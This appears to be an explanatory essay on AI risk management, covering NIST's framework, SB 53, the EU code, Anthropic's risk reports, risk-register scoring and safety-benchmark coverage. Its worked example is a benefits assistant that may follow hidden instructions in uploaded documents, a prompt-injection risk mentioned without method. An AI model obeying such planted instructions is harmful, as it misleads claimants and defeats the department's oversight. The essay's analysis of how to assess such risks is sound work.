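NIST's *Artificial Intelligence Risk Management Framework (AI RMF 1.0)* (2023) is the only one of these documents with an explicit duty to list the risks nobody has measured (MEASURE 1.1). The framework is not binding, although a buyer could write that duty into a contract. The duty could also change. NIST is revising the framework, partly because a White House plan told the agency to remove references to misinformation, diversity and climate change, though MEASURE 1.1 mentions none of these.

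*Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) explains how the law treats the other two kinds of document. Developers can sign the EU code to show that they comply with the AI Act. Those that do not sign must show compliance another way, and the Act gave the Commission power to fine them from August 2026, by up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. California's SB 53 requires large developers to publish a safety framework and allows fines of up to $1 million per violation, though it is unclear what counts as a violation. Anthropic addresses SB 53 in a separate document, so breaking its own rules on risk reports would not automatically break the law.

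Anthropic must get an outside review of a risk report whenever the Long-Term Benefit Trust asks for one, though that review can be private. Otherwise, it must get one only if the report covers a model that has crossed the threshold for automated AI research and the public version leaves out so much that readers could not judge the conclusions. In that case, the reviewers must comment on whether the full report contains enough information to assess the risks. Anthropic also commissions a yearly outside check of whether it followed its procedures, but this does not cover whether its conclusions were right. Williams and Freund think the reports make the company more transparent but "still largely rely on self-reporting".

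### A risk register with no room for "not known"

Most organisations use a simpler risk register that gives each risk a score. The UK government's *AI Risk Management Toolkit* (2026), for public bodies that build, buy or use AI, is a recent example. A team must score each risk's likelihood and impact from 1 to 5, then multiply the two to get the risk score. A likelihood of 1 means below 5%, 2 means 5 to 20%, 3 means 20 to 50%, 4 means 50 to 80%, and 5 means above 80%.

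The scoring rules have no option for "not known". The toolkit notes that AI is too new to have much historical data, and tells teams to combine the records they have with model tests, expert judgement and trials. If a team cannot quantify an impact, the toolkit says it should consult experts and choose a "sensible" score. This is reasonable advice on how to estimate, but a reader who sees only the score cannot tell whether it is based on extensive testing or only on a discussion.

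Suppose a department is about to launch an AI assistant that answers questions about benefits, but nobody has tested whether it follows instructions hidden in documents that claimants upload.

| Risk | Likelihood | Impact | Score if the blank is left out | Score if the blank becomes a 3 | Possible scores |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong advice to claimants | 4 | 4 | 16 (first) | 16 (first) | 16 |
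| Hidden instructions | Not tested | 4 | None (last) | 12 (second) | 4 to 20 |
| Costs above budget | 2 | 3 | 6 (second) | 6 (third) | 6 |

Leaving the likelihood cell blank drops the untested risk to the bottom of the list. Entering a middle score moves it up to second place and amounts to claiming that the likelihood is between 20 and 50%, even though the score looks neutral. The true score could put the risk anywhere from first to last. If the impact were also unknown, two middle scores would multiply to 9, while the possible results would run from 1 to 25.

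If the department can afford to deal with only two of these risks, leaving the cell blank means the money goes to the budget problem. This is a mistake if the likelihood of hidden instructions is at least 5%, the point at which its likelihood rating rises from 1 to 2 and its score from 4 to 8. The team only needs to know which side of this switch point the risk is on, which may be much easier than estimating the likelihood precisely.

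A middle score also weakens the reason to test, because confirming the 3 changes nothing and finding a 4 or 5 makes the project look worse. The scale also gives a 4% chance of disaster and a one-in-a-million chance the same score of 1. Even with the maximum impact, either would total 5 and rank below the budget problem.

### What developers test and promise

Most AI safety benchmarks test for risks that researchers already understand. In *How Should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?*, Yu, Engelmann and colleagues (2026) sorted 210 of them. Of these, 170 covered predefined risks with known triggers, such as a fixed list of jailbreaks. Another 33 searched for new forms of a familiar problem, for example by generating attacks automatically. Five covered problems that researchers had documented elsewhere but seldom treated as safety issues, such as a model's failures on unfamiliar kinds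 of data. Only two could reveal behaviour that nobody had foreseen.

Some of this imbalance is natural, because nobody can write benchmark questions and a way to score the answers for a hazard they have never imagined. The lack of information about scope would be easier to fix. Yu and colleagues recommend that every benchmark come with a statement of which risks it covers and which it excludes, and found that only 72 of the 210 were explicit about this. A buyer who sees a good score on one of the other 138 may not be able to tell what the test left out.

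Benchmarks can also omit a factor that determines the size of a risk. Yu and colleagues suggest multiplying the share of harmful requests that a model fails to refuse by how common such requests are in real use. Claude 3 Haiku, an older model, refused 97.8% of test requests about self-harm and 84.8% of those for sexual content. In a collection of real conversations, such requests made up 0.05% and 5.93% of the total. The estimated share of all requests that are harmful and get an answer is then

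self-harm: (1 − 0.978) × 0.05% ≈ 0.001%

sexual content: (1 − 0.848) × 5.93% ≈ 0.9%.

The second figure is about 800 times the first, although the refusal rates are fairly close. (The paper's table gives a lower figure for sexual content, which does not follow from its formula.) Neither figure accounts for severity, and a single answer about self-harm may do far more damage than one about sexual content. Only 36 of the 210 benchmarks distinguished between levels of severity, and 14 of those included a justification for the levels.

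Companies' safety frameworks have similar gaps. Stelling and colleagues scored 12 of them on 65 criteria adapted from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Scores ranged from 8% (Cohere) to 34% (Anthropic), with a median of 18%. Most companies scored near zero on commitments to look for previously unknown risks, because they work from fixed categories such as biological weapons and cyber attacks. All 12 scored below 25% on defining how much risk they would tolerate. Without a stated tolerance, a company has no decision threshold and can't work out whether an unknown would cross it.

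Stelling and colleagues assessed written promises, not practice, so the low scores do not prove that companies ignore unknown risks. The criteria follow an earlier paper by one of the same researchers, and the study came out before Anthropic rewrote its policy in February 2026. But a company that adopted the best practice already in use on every criterion would score 54%, three times the median, so companies could make up much of the shortfall without new science.

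### Rating the knowledge behind an estimate

One proposed improvement is to put a "strength of knowledge" rating beside each estimate. *Applications of Risk Science to AI Fairness Evaluation* (Wilson, Kang and colleagues, 2026) describes a scheme by the risk researchers Flage and Aven that rates knowledge as strong, moderate or weak. The rating depends on whether the data are reliable, the assumptions are reasonable, the experts agree and the underlying process is well understood. An assessor can also replace a single figure with a range, for example by stating a 25 to 50% chance that a model gives inaccurate information instead of a 40% chance.

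For the benefits assistant, the department might have strong knowledge about wrong advice, moderate knowledge about costs and weak knowledge about hidden instructions. The team should keep these grades out of the multiplication, because weak knowledge does not make a risk larger or smaller. A reader who sees "weak" beside the middle score of 3 should try the other four values before relying on the ranking. A "weak" grade does not mean the assessors did poor work. Wilson and colleagues point out that a careful assessment based on poor data can be better than one with good data and hidden assumptions.

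Such ratings would be a large change from current practice. Wilson and colleagues reviewed studies of whether AI hiring tools are fair and found that 75% of the results included no estimate of variability. Researchers who leave out ordinary statistical error are unlikely to rate their deeper doubts unless a journal or regulator asks them to.

### Entries that expire

A grade describes what people knew when they wrote it. In October 2026, *Accountable partial understanding* (Dykstra, 2026) proposed a way to keep such records up to date. The paper is about AI agents that write code, change security settings and explain their own actions faster than people can review them. Dykstra argues that since nobody will fully understand such systems, an organisation should at least be accountable for the limits of what it understands.

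The proposal sets six conditions. The organisation has to define the scope of its understanding and state its assumptions, provide evidence that others can inspect, name who is responsible, and show what remains unknown. People must also be able to act on the record, and somebody has to maintain it as the system changes. A missing-evidence register already has a place for most of this. The main addition is to track each assumption and, if one fails, withdraw whatever depends on it.

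The department might assume, for example, that claimants can upload only scanned letters, and link the entry to the software setting that enforces this. If someone later allows web pages, the entry and the approval based on it expire until the owner has reviewed the change. Dykstra proposes measuring "invalidation latency", the time between an assumption failing and the organisation responding. Anthropic wrongly assumed for eleven months that its biological classifiers covered everyone they needed to cover.

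Dykstra illustrates the idea with three examples (a coding agent, a cyber-defence agent and an update to an insulin delivery system) but reports no trial. The likely difficulty is volume, since a developer that changes its models every few weeks could have hundreds of entries expire at once, and busy owners would soon renew them without reviewing them. Automatic expiry is probably workable only for entries that could change a decision.

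### Objections to recording doubts

Any duty to disclose uncertainty encourages boilerplate, because a lawyer can write "some risks may not have been identified" once and paste it into every report. Stelling and colleagues found comparable wording in existing frameworks, in which companies promise to act "as appropriate" or say they "may consider" serious steps such as a pause. A template can make this harder by requiring details that differ from case to case, such as a range, a switch point and a named owner. Keeping the list of disclosures short also helps, as the NRC's reactor guidance does by reserving "key" for assumptions that could change the result.

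A list of untested weaknesses would be useful to attackers, who, as Dykstra notes, need only one gap that the defenders missed. This is a good reason to keep some entries private, but they should still be written down. Under its policy, Anthropic may redact a report for public safety, but it has to disclose that each redaction exists and show the complete report to at least 200 employees. Any outside reviewers receive a nearly complete version and comment on whether the redactions are reasonable. A public report could similarly state that one untested route might change the rating, without describing the route. Each additional reader increases the chance of a leak, though, so a developer may have to close the most dangerous gaps before circulating the details.

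Teams might also respond to a register by looking for fewer hazards. Under MEASURE 1.1, only a risk that somebody has identified can count as unmeasured, so an organisation that lists fewer risks has fewer gaps to explain. Giving every untested risk the worst credible score until someone tests it would remove part of the problem. Hidden instructions would then start at 20, and a test could only lower the score. But this rule gives the team an even stronger reason to leave the hazard off the list, so someone outside the team has to help write the list. NIST already recommends involving independent assessors, or internal experts who did not build the system, in regular assessments.

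Company lawyers may also object to recording a doubt, because in a lawsuit it could become proof that the company knew about a danger and released the product anyway. SB 53 may add to their caution, because a company that promises less in its framework has less to violate. But leaving the doubt out also carries legal risks. Courts in negligence cases generally ask what a reasonable company should have known, and SB 53 forbids materially misleading statements about catastrophic risk. An entry that includes the doubt, a planned test and a reasoned decision is evidence of care. A recorded doubt is most damaging to a company that then ignored it, and a law that protected such a company would defeat the purpose of the record.

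Legislators could protect the others. The US aviation regulator generally waives penalties for pilots who promptly report their own unintentional violations, so that it learns about them. A similar rule for AI could stop plaintiffs from using a recorded doubt as an admission, provided that the company followed up on the doubt by the date in the entry.
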